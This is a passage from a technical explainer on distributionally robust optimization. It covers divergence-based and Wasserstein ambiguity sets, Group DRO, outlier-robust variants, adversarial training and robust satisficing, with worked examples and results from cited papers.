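The function $\phi$ is convex with $\phi(1)=0$. The quantity $\mathbb{E}_P[\phi(w)]$ is an $f$-divergence of $Q$ from $P$ (most papers write $f$ for $\phi$), and $\rho$ is the radius of the set. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) interprets this as importance weighting when the target distribution is unknown.

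Suppose that 90% of customers belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority, and that a model has the same loss on everyone within each group.

| Loss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Minority (10%) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Worst group | 1.0 | 0.5 |

ERM selects A, which has the lower average loss. DRO selects B if the ambiguity set allows the worst 20% of customers, or the minority alone, to become the whole population. It can also select B with smaller sets. If the minority's share of the target population is $m$, the expected losses are $0.2+0.8m$ for A and $0.3+0.2m$ for B, which are equal at $m=1/6$. DRO therefore selects B whenever the set allows the minority's share to rise from 10% to more than about 17%.

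### Three divergences and their duals

With $n$ training examples, the inner maximum has $n$ unknown weights. Duality reduces these to two numbers. Give the divergence constraint a multiplier $\tau\ge 0$ and the constraint on the average weight a multiplier $\eta$. The problem becomes

$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(\ell-\eta)-\tau\phi(w)\big]+\tau\rho+\eta,$$

and each example's weight can now be chosen separately. With the convex conjugate $\phi^*(s)=\max_{t\ge0}\{st-\phi(t)\}$, the result is

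$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal U(P)}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\tau\ge0,\,\eta}\Big\{\tau\rho+\eta+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\tau\,\phi^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\tau}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Training can minimise over the model, $\tau$ and $\eta$ together. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the whole problem is convex.

**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.** Here $\phi(t)=t\log t-t+1$ and $\phi^*(s)=e^s-1$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives $\eta=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\tau}]$, and the worst-case loss is

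$$\min_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\rho+\tau\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]\Big\}.$$

The worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) connects the KL divergence with the entropic risk measure, which is the term $\tau\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\tau}]$. If the loss has heavy tails, this expectation can be infinite for every $\tau$, in which case the worst-case loss is also infinite.

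**Chi-squared divergence.** With $\phi(t)=\frac12(t-1)^2$, the constraint is $\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]\le2\rho$. Write $\bar\ell$ for the average loss. Since the weights average 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]=\bar\ell+\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)(\ell-\bar\ell)\big]\le\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

Equality holds for $w=1+\sqrt{2\rho}\,(\ell-\bar\ell)/\mathrm{sd}(\ell)$, provided none of these weights is negative. If some are, the worst case lies below the bound. In the example, the standard deviation of the loss is 0.24 for A and 0.06 for B. With $\rho=0.5$, the worst-case losses are therefore 0.52 for A and 0.38 for B, and in both cases the weights raise the minority's share to 40%.

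Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, used this identity to guard against overfitting, with a radius proportional to $1/n$. They also point out that adding a standard deviation to the average loss generally gives a non-convex problem, whereas the robust objective is convex because it is a maximum of convex functions.

**Conditional value at risk (CVaR).** This measure comes from finance. Let $\phi(t)=0$ for $0\le t\le1/\alpha$ and infinity above that, so that no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. The worst choice puts the full weight on the fraction $\alpha$ of cases with the highest losses, and the objective is their mean loss:

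$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest. For model A with $\alpha=0.2$, the best $\eta$ is also $0.2$, and the formula gives $0.2+5\times0.1\times0.8=0.6$, as in the table.

CVaR at level $\alpha$ is also the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the whole. A low value therefore guarantees a low loss for every group of at least that size, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove this guarantee in *DORO* and extend it to chi-squared sets with a large enough radius. The bound may be loose, however, because the worst 10% of cases may come from every group rather than from one minority.

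Training in small batches introduces a bias, because the worst fifth of a batch is not a random sample from the worst fifth of the data. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) proved in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that for CVaR and bounded losses the bias in the objective shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where $n$ is now the batch size. In their experiments with linear models on handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the bias was negligible even with batches of 10. Their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that use all the data at every step.

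### How large a radius

For the chi-squared divergence, the radius needed to include a given target is

$$\rho=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)^2\big]=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]-1\big).$$

This is half the variance of the importance weights, which also determines how much precision is lost by weighting when the target is known. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to $y=x^2$, the set needs a radius of 0.75 to include the shift in $x$. A radius of 0.22 is enough to include the change in the unrecorded variable that lowered the probability of $Y=1$ from 0.72 to 0.42. These sets can therefore include concept shift, as long as both labels occur in the training data at the affected inputs.

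The required radius becomes very large with many features, and the earlier shift in twenty features needs a radius of about 74. But shifting entirely to a group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the training data gives its members weight $1/\alpha$ and everyone else weight 0, which requires a radius of only $\frac12(1/\alpha-1)$. The set that covers the shift in twenty features therefore also contains the shift to every group that makes up at least one in 150 of the population. A developer who expects only the shift in twenty features would have to train against all of these group shifts as well.

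Training against larger sets also takes more data. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) study the Cressie-Read family of divergences, in which $\phi(t)$ grows like $t^k$. Chi-squared has $k=2$, and KL is the limit as $k$ approaches 1. Smaller values of $k$ give larger sets at the same radius. The gap between the trained model's worst-case loss and the best achievable one shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ for $k=2$, but only as $n^{-1/3}$ for $k=1.5$, and no method can do substantially better in general. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as much data for $k=2$ and eight times as much for $k=1.5$.

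Duchi and Namkoong regard the right choice of $\phi$ and $\rho$ as an open question, but offer a heuristic. The heuristic is to sort the training examples by label value, divide them into five equal groups, hold out a fifth of each, and choose the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. This assumes that differences within the training data resemble the shift to come.

One simulation used linear classifiers trained on 100 points with five features, then rotated the true boundary between the classes, which is a concept shift. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the most robust setting had the lowest under large rotations. This matches the theory, which predicts that protection against shift increases the average loss when no shift occurs. But the experiment measured the hinge loss, a convex substitute for the number of mistakes, and the difference between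 the two matters in classification.

Reweighting cannot add inputs that the training data lack, such as customers on a new tariff, however large the radius. Uncertainty sets based on the Wasserstein distance avoid this limit because they include distributions in which examples have moved to new inputs.

### Robust classification can lead back to ERM

Suppose the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The worst-case distribution then moves weight from correct predictions to mistakes, and the amount it can move depends only on the model's error rate $e$. The worst-case error is $\min(1,e/\alpha)$ for CVaR and $e+\sqrt{2\rho\,e(1-e)}$, capped at 1, for chi-squared. Both increase with $e$ until they reach 1, so the model with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error, although models whose worst-case error is 1 are tied. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this for $f$-divergence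 sets in general in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*

DRO selects a different model in the earlier example if the losses are error rates. Model A is now wrong about every minority customer and 20% of the majority, or 28% of all customers. Model B is wrong about 32%. CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ is 56% for A and 64% for B, so DRO selects A, as ERM does. It selected B before because each model's loss was uniform within each group, so putting more weight on high losses always put more weight on the minority.

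In practice, training minimises a smooth surrogate such as the logistic loss, not the number of mistakes. For such losses, Hu and colleagues also show that if the training distribution is known exactly and the model class contains every function, robust training with the usual surrogates has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the *training* distribution. They also show that with finite data and any differentiable model with a single numerical output, every stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which rises faster on badly fitted examples.

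Despite the finite-data result, the two methods can produce different classifiers, because a steeper loss can change the boundary drawn by a model too simple for its task. But the new boundary may not make fewer mistakes after a shift, and a steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers. The objection is weaker in regression, because developers often train and test with the same loss and therefore want robustness in that loss.

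Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to letting each example be weighted separately. They propose grouping the examples and allowing only the groups' shares to change. In the error-rate example, the worst-group errors are 100% for A and 50% for B, so the method selects B again if the set of allowed shares is large enough.

They tested linear classifiers on eight data sets, with classes as the groups and a KL radius of 0.5. Weighting each example separately gave a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight. On the Adult data set, the worst-case error over changes in class proportions was 30.4% for both ERM and separate weighting. Weighting by class lowered it to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. The test used the same groups and radius as the training, so it shows that the method achieves its objective but doesn't show whether real shifts take this form.

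Singh and colleagues restrict the weights differently, by letting them depend only on variables that an expert expects to change. For example, the age distribution might differ between a city hospital and a rural one while the other variables keep the same relation to age. The set then contains only distributions that differ in their mix of ages, and only by a limited amount. The method assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders and that none of the recorded variables causes the ones that shift.

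### Group DRO

If the set contains every possible mixture of $m$ named groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, no divergence or radius is needed. The expected loss is linear in the groups' shares, so its maximum always lies at a single group:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal H}\ \max_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

This is Group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed an algorithm that makes it practical for large networks. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group alongside the network's parameters $\theta$, and repeats three steps:

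1. Draw a training example from some group $g$ and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the group weights to sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$.

Groups with high losses gain weight until the model improves on them. Suppose both groups start with a weight of one half, $\eta_q=1$ (an unusually large value), and the model stays fixed at A. One update for each group raises the minority's weight to 69%, and a second round raises it to 83%. For convex losses, the error after $T$ steps shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. Training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The method needs group labels only during training.

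Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks with a known spurious feature. In Waterbirds, the network classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and most training pictures show them against the matching background. In CelebA, it predicts whether a celebrity is blond, and very few of the blond people in the training set are men. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are common in the contradictions. In each task, a group is the set of examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature.

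The first attempt largely failed. With the usual regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data, both ERM and Group DRO fitted almost every training example. On CelebA, both had a worst-group test accuracy of only 41.1%. On MultiNLI, Group DRO was less than a point better than ERM. The only large gain was on Waterbirds, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%. As in Byrd and Lipton's experiment with importance weights, the cause was that the training losses were close to zero in every group.

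Much stronger regularisation kept the networks from fitting all the training data, so training had to trade performance on one group for performance on another. With a large penalty on the size of the parameters, Group DRO reached 86.7% on CelebA's worst group, while ERM fell to 37.8%. For the language model on MultiNLI, a larger penalty did not help, but stopping training early did. The table gives worst-group accuracy after Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularisation separately for each method, which makes the comparison fairer. "Equal sampling" means ordinary training in which each example is equally likely to come from any group.

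| Data set | Smallest group in training | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's. Part of its advantage in worst-group accuracy came from a correction for group size. In the strongly regularised Waterbirds network, accuracy dropped between training and test by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. The correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune, which makes training fit small groups more closely. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

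Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and under mild conditions, the robust solution also minimises the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights, though it may not be the only minimiser. Finding those weights is as hard as solving the robust problem. For neural networks, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

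### Simple group balancing

On the two image tasks in the table, equal sampling provides most of the improvement without inner maximisation, which suggests that balance accounts for much of the gain. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared the leading methods of the time with simple balancing, which either discards examples from the larger classes or groups, or gives the smaller ones more weight. Balancing matched the best methods on the usual worst-group benchmarks, trained faster and added no settings to tune.

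They found that group information mattered most for choosing between trained models, and less during training. Sagawa and colleagues used it at both stages, since they stopped training at the point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. A developer who can label the groups in only a small part of the data should therefore probably use that part for validation.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains why discarding data helps linear classifiers that maximise the margin between two classes. The boundary of such a classifier depends on the most extreme examples. If the data have heavy tails, a large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, and they pull the boundary towards the spurious feature. The paper proves that, under these conditions, cutting every group to the same size lowers the worst-group error.

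Balancing is not always the best choice. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, and Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) place Group DRO, reweighting and several other methods in one framework and tune them together. Across image tasks and models trained to predict human preferences, the best method depended on the task, the measure of success and the validation data, and combinations often did better than any single method.

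### Outliers attract the weight

Reweighting by loss cannot distinguish a neglected minority from mistakes in the data, because both have high losses. If 5% of the labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses, they account for a quarter of the weight in CVaR at 20%.

Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the effect on COMPAS, a data set for predicting reoffending. They trained a small network on 5,049 records with ERM, CVaR and chi-squared DRO. Both robust methods were less accurate than ERM, on average and for the worst of four demographic groups. Their accuracy also fluctuated sharply during training, although their losses fell steadily.

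The researchers then removed the 200 records with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 records. The robust methods became accurate and stable on the remaining data. This alone does not prove that bad records had caused the earlier problems, because removing a fifth of the data by loss also removes people who are merely hard to predict. More convincingly, when the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ERM became only slightly worse, but the robust methods lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

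Their remedy, DORO, discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. It improved accuracy and stability on COMPAS, CelebA and a set of online comments. But the result is sensitive to $\epsilon$. In the example with models A and B, discarding 5% removes half of the minority, and the mean loss over the worst 20% of the remainder is 0.41 for A and 0.35 for B, so the method still selects B. Discarding 10% removes the whole minority and leaves losses of 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, so the method selects A. Trimming by loss alone relies on erroneous examples having higher losses than examples from the people the method is supposed to protect.

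In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) treat contamination as happening before training and distribution shift as happening afterwards. They object that DORO's guarantees apply to the exact minimiser of its objective, and that nobody has shown that its algorithm comes close to that minimiser.

Their own algorithm has such a guarantee for linear models with convex losses that grow no faster than linearly, such as the logistic and hinge losses. An adversary may replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples with anything. Instead of averaging over the examples as ordinary training does, the algorithm uses robust mean estimation, which computes averages that a small fraction of bad points cannot move far. With enough data, the worst-case loss of the resulting model exceeds the best possible one by at most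 an amount proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so reducing contamination from 4% to 1% halves the bound. The guarantee holds for ambiguity sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which are defined by moving examples instead of reweighting them. It does not extend to CVaR, chi-squared or KL sets, because their worst-case weights would still put more weight on the outliers.

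## Robust optimisation by moving the training data

Wasserstein DRO uses the same worst-case objective but moves training examples instead of reweighting them, so it can guard against inputs that are not in the training data.

### The Wasserstein distance and its ambiguity set

The Wasserstein distance of order 1 between a source and a target distribution is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the source into the target. Suppose the source puts half its probability at 0 and half at 1, while the target puts half at 0 and half at 3. Leaving the half at 0 in place and moving the other half from 1 to 3 gives an average distance of 1. Moving the half at 0 to 3 and the half at 1 to 0 gives an average distance of 2. The smallest possible average is 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.

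In general, let $z=(x,y)$ be an example, $d$ a distance between examples, and $\Gamma(P,Q)$ the set of transport plans, which specify how much mass goes from each point of $P$ to each point of $Q$. The distance of order $p$ is

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim\gamma}\big[d(Z,Z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Higher orders penalise long moves more heavily. In the example, the distance of order 2 is about 1.41, and as the order $p$ grows, the distance approaches 2, the length of the longest move.

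The KL and chi-squared divergences ignore how far apart points are. Both are infinite here, because the source never produces a 3. They would still be infinite if the target had 1.01 instead of 3, although $W_1$ would fall to 0.005. *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2017) cites an image-retrieval example in which a KL set favoured a pathological distribution over the true one, because the divergence ignores how similar colours are.

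The Wasserstein ambiguity set of radius $r$ contains every distribution within distance $r$ of the training sample $\hat P_n$, which puts probability $1/n$ on each example:

$$\mathcal U=\{Q: W_p(\hat P_n,Q)\le r\}.$$

The earlier shift of twenty independent features by half a standard deviation each required a chi-squared radius of about 74, but its Wasserstein distance is only $0.5\sqrt{20}\approx2.2$ standard deviations. However, a Wasserstein set of that radius also allows any single feature to move by 2.2 standard deviations in every example.

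*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the geometry as encoding which shifts are plausible and the radius as controlling their size. The developer has to choose that geometry. To cover customers on a new phone tariff, for instance, they must decide how far the new tariff lies from the old ones. A common choice is to treat different labels as infinitely far apart, so that only inputs move. The class proportions then stay fixed, and the set excludes label shift. It can still include concept shift, because an example that moves keeps its label and may land where a different label used to be correct.

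### The dual puts a price on distance

The inner maximum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but duality again simplifies it. Give the limit on transport a multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price per unit of distance. For order 1 and a positive radius,

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{z}\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)\big]\Big\},$$

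where $\ell(z)$ is the model's loss at $z$. Inside the brackets, training example $z_i$ moves to a new location $z$. The first term is the loss there and the second is the price of the move, so the example moves only if the gain in loss exceeds the price. The price replaces the shared budget, which means that each example can be treated separately. The term $\lambda r$ is the value of the whole budget at that price. A low price makes long moves attractive and a high price makes the budget expensive, and the minimum over $\lambda$ balances the two. For order $p$, the formula has $d^p$ in place of $d$ and $r^p$ in place of $r$. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves the equality for a class of losses that includes all continuous ones.

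A common practical variant fixes the weight of the penalty for moving the data and drops the radius. For a neural network, each training step takes a few gradient steps on a batch of inputs to increase the loss minus the penalty, then updates the network on the moved inputs. The search can stop at a local maximum and underestimate the worst case.

### For linear models, robustness is a penalty on the weights

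Suppose a linear model predicts $\beta^\top x$ with the absolute loss $|y-\beta^\top x|$, and inputs can move anywhere while labels stay fixed. Moving an input by $\delta$ changes the prediction by $\beta^\top\delta$, which is at most $\|\beta\|_*\|\delta\|$. Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, the largest change in prediction that a move of length 1 can cause. For Euclidean distance, it is the Euclidean length of $\beta$.

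In the dual, a price below $\|\beta\|_*$ makes it profitable to move an input ever further, and the maximum is infinite. At any higher price the input does best to stay where it is, and the inner maximum is simply the original loss. The best price is therefore $\lambda=\|\beta\|_*$, and

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[|Y-\beta^\top X|\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-\beta^\top x_i|+r\,\|\beta\|_*.$$

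At radius 0.1, a model with an average loss of 0.20 and weights of norm 5 has a worst-case loss of $0.20+0.1\times5=0.70$. A second model with an average loss of 0.45 and weights of norm 1 has a worst-case loss of $0.45+0.1\times1=0.55$. ERM selects the first model and DRO the second. DRO's choice changes at a radius of 0.0625, where both models have a worst-case loss of about 0.51.

The penalty depends on how distance is measured. If the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso, a standard method that tends to set some weights to zero. If labels can move as well, Chen and Paschalidis obtain a penalty equal to the dual norm of the longer vector $(-\beta,1)$.

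Wasserstein DRO is therefore equivalent here to a familiar kind of regularised regression. The penalty coefficient can be interpreted as the size of the shift to guard against, but a developer who tuned it in the usual way could arrive at the same model. The penalty does not depend on which examples have high losses, so outliers do not get extra weight as they do in CVaR or chi-squared DRO. Chen and Paschalidis designed their method to resist outliers because they wanted to identify patients who had received abnormally high radiation doses in CT scans.

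For other losses, the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the data replaces the norm. If the loss never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the worst case of order 1 is at most the average loss plus $rL$. This bound is exact for convex losses when examples can move anywhere, but computing the steepest slope is intractable in general, even for some convex losses.

The squared loss needs a different order. It grows faster than distance, so at order 1 a single far-flung example can make the worst case infinite unless all the weights are zero. At order 2, with only inputs moving, the worst-case mean squared error is

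$$\big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+r\|\beta\|_*\big)^2,$$

in which the effect of the weights depends on how well the model fits. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) shows that for higher orders an exact equivalence with a simple norm penalty exists only for linear and absolute-value losses. For a broad class of smooth losses there is an approximate version. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) shows that robust training is asymptotically equivalent to adding a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. At order 2 this penalty is $r$ times the root mean square of the gradient's size.

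### Adversarial training caps every move

Adversarial training prepares a model for inputs that somebody has altered slightly to mislead it. It replaces each training input with the worst one within a distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),Y)\Big].$$

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that this is equivalent to DRO with fixed labels and a Wasserstein set of infinite order, which limits the furthest distance any mass can move. Any rule that moves each input by at most $\varepsilon$ produces a distribution inside the set. Conversely, every distribution in the set has a transport plan that moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$, and an adversary could follow that plan. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves the same equivalence using a transport distance that is infinite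 if any label changes.

Sets of finite order limit an average of the distances moved instead, so some examples can move far if others move little. Pydi and Jog show that an adversary limited in this way is at least as powerful as one whose every move is capped at the same size. For the linear model with absolute loss, the two are equally powerful at order 1, since capping every move at $r$ also adds $r\|\beta\|_*$ to the average loss.

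In classification, limiting how far each example can move can give a very different worst-case error from limiting the average movement. Suppose a classifier gets every example right, 20% of the examples lie 0.2 from its decision boundary, and the other 80% lie 2 away. If no example can move by more than 0.1, none reaches the boundary and the worst-case error is zero. If the limit of 0.1 applies only to the average, the nearer 20% can all cross, which uses 0.04 of the allowed average. The remaining 0.06 is enough to move another 3% across from a distance of 2, so the worst-case error is 23%.

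The right budget depends on the expected change. A cap on each move suits a recalibrated sensor that alters every reading a little. If a few inputs change drastically and the rest stay the same, the target distribution lies outside the capped set but may lie inside the set that limits only the average move. The cap also makes desirable statistical properties hard to establish. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes it as a transport cost that is zero up to $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond, and because of this jump the adversarial risk is not continuous in general.

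Worst-case moves also affect the objective differently from random noise. In linear regression with squared loss, Hanselle and colleagues show that adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the inputs adds $\sigma^2\|\beta\|_2^2$ to the objective, which is the ordinary ridge penalty. For Wasserstein DRO with a small radius $r$, the penalty they obtain is $2r\|\beta\|_*$ times the mean absolute residual, so large weights are penalised more when the model fits badly.

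### A radius for sampling error, or for a real shift

Most theorists choose the radius to guard against sampling error. The training sample differs from the source distribution by chance, but a large enough set around the sample contains the source with high probability. When it does, the worst-case loss over the set is an upper bound on the source loss.

Li and colleagues trace how this theory developed. The first general guarantees set the radius in proportion to $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data. Halving the radius therefore takes four times as much data in two dimensions and about a million times as much in twenty. Later work avoided this by seeking weaker guarantees. For linear models, a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ is enough, whatever the dimension. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) shows that, with such a radius, the true loss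 of every candidate model is, with high probability, at most its average training loss plus a penalty that depends on the radius and the weights. Another approach requires the set to contain a distribution with the same optimal model as the source, but not necessarily the source itself.

These shrinking radii do not protect against a lasting shift. A radius of $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.1 with 100 examples and 0.01 with 10,000. If a new sensor adds 0.5 to every reading, the target is 0.5 away from the source in both cases, so it lies further outside the set when the sample is larger. Choosing the radius by cross-validation on source data has the same weakness. The developer needs information about the likely shift that the source data does not contain.

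### What robustness costs, and when it pays

Li and colleagues derive bounds for the loss in the target environment. They measure excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of the best possible model for the target. Let $W$ be the order-1 distance between source and target, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of the loss over all candidate models. The bounds also cover robust satisficing, a method introduced in 2023 that sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius. The developer picks a source loss $t$ slightly above the lowest achievable one, and training finds the model with the smallest $k$ such that

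$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le t+k\,W_1(\hat P_n,Q)\quad\text{for every distribution }Q.$$

The number $k$, called the fragility, limits how fast the loss can rise as the data move away from the training sample. For a linear model with absolute loss and movable inputs, the method selects the model with the smallest weights among those whose average loss is at most $t$. In the earlier comparison, $t=0.30$ selects the model with norm 5, and $t=0.45$ selects the model with norm 1.

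The table gives the parts of the bounds that differ between methods. All three bounds also contain the difference between the best achievable source and target losses, and a sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

| Method | Cost of the shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $LW$ | 0 |
| DRO with radius $r$ | $L\max(W-r,0)$ | $\Lambda_r$ |
| Robust satisficing with tolerance $\epsilon$ | $kW$ | $\epsilon$ |

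$\Lambda_r$ is how much the best source model's loss can rise within the radius, and $\epsilon$ is the gap between $t$ and the lowest achievable training loss. DRO reduces the distance that counts, while robust satisficing reduces the rate at which loss grows with distance, since $k$ is never greater than $L$.

These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound for one method does not guarantee a smaller loss. The DRO bound is also not always smaller than the ERM bound, because $\Lambda_r$ can be as large as $Lr$. The two terms for DRO then add up to $LW$ for any radius up to $W$, the same as for ERM. DRO improves the bound only if the best source model is less sensitive than the steepest slope $L$ allows.

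In an example from the paper, a decision $x$ between 0 and 1 has loss $|1-xz|$, and $z$ is always 1 in the source. ERM chooses $x=1$, and so does DRO for every radius below 1, because lowering $x$ would increase the source loss by more than it would reduce the penalty for sensitivity. Robust satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 chooses $x=0.4$. If $z$ becomes 3, its loss is 0.2, compared with 2 for ERM. If $z$ stays at 1, its loss is 0.6, compared with 0 for ERM, and if $z$ falls to 0.5, its loss is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for ERM. Robust satisficing does better than ERM only if $z$ becomes negative or rises above about 1.43.

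Li and colleagues therefore compare the two methods under partial knowledge of the shift. Their bounds favour DRO when the size of the shift is known but not its direction, because the size can serve as the radius, but can favour robust satisficing when the direction is known and the size has been badly underestimated.

They tested the first case with a retailer who orders two products before knowing the demand. Running short costs 3 per unit for one product and 5 for the other, while each leftover unit costs 1. With an unrestricted set of order 1, DRO would have reduced to ERM, because the steepest slope of the loss is the same for every order quantity. They therefore restricted the set to normal distributions with shifted means. Over 500 random directions, DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. Under DRO, the retailer ordered more of the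 product with the costlier shortages, which saved a lot when demand for that product rose but increased losses when demand rose mainly for the other.

The second case was a network of ten stores facing a rise in demand. When the planner underestimated the rise, both robust methods generally had lower costs than ERM, and robust satisficing did best when the underestimate was large. When the planner overestimated the rise and early orders were cheap, DRO led to far too much stock and did substantially worse than ERM. A planner who knows that demand will rise could instead raise the forecast, but the experiment did not include this simpler method.

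### More plausible worst cases

A Wasserstein set limits how far a distribution can be from the training data, but it can still include unrealistic distributions. With 1,000 examples, moving one of them by 100 uses as much of an order-1 budget as moving all of them by 0.1. The worst-case distribution may also be concentrated on a few isolated points, although real measurements usually vary continuously.

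Sinkhorn sets spread the mass out. The Sinkhorn discrepancy is a Wasserstein distance with an entropy term that penalises transport plans for departing from a reference distribution $\nu$. With $\kappa$ for the strength of this term, the inner maximum in the dual becomes a soft maximum:

$$\lambda\kappa\log\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\nu}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\ell(Z)-\lambda\,d(Z,z_i)}{\lambda\kappa}\Big)\Big].$$

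Each example now spreads over many locations, with more mass where the loss is high and the distance is small. The reference distribution can include prior knowledge, which *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) describes as particularly useful when data are scarce. The paper also shows that a standard control problem remains convex with these sets. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) gives algorithms that return the worst-case distribution along with the robust decision, so a developer can inspect that distribution or use it as a stress test. The method still works poorly if the reference distribution is poor. *Robust Generalization with Adaptive Optimal Transport Priors for Decision-Focused Learning* (Sun and Liu, 2026) replaces the fixed reference with one for each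 class, learned from plentiful related data, and reports better results than earlier DRO methods when only a few labelled examples are available.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into realistic examples step by step. The ambiguity set contains the distributions that a diffusion model can generate while its training loss on the original data stays below a limit. This limit controls the KL divergence in the opposite direction from ordinary KL sets, so the diffusion model can generate inputs that the training data lack. Training alternates between adjusting the diffusion model to produce examples that raise the predictor's loss and fitting the predictor to those examples.

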